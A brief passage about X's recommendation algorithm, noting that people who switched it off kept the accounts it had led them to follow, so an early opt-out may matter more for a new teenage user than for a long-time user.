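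People who switched off X's algorithm kept the accounts it had led them to follow, so an opt-out might do more for a teenager who uses it on her first day than for someone who has followed the algorithm's suggestions for ten years.
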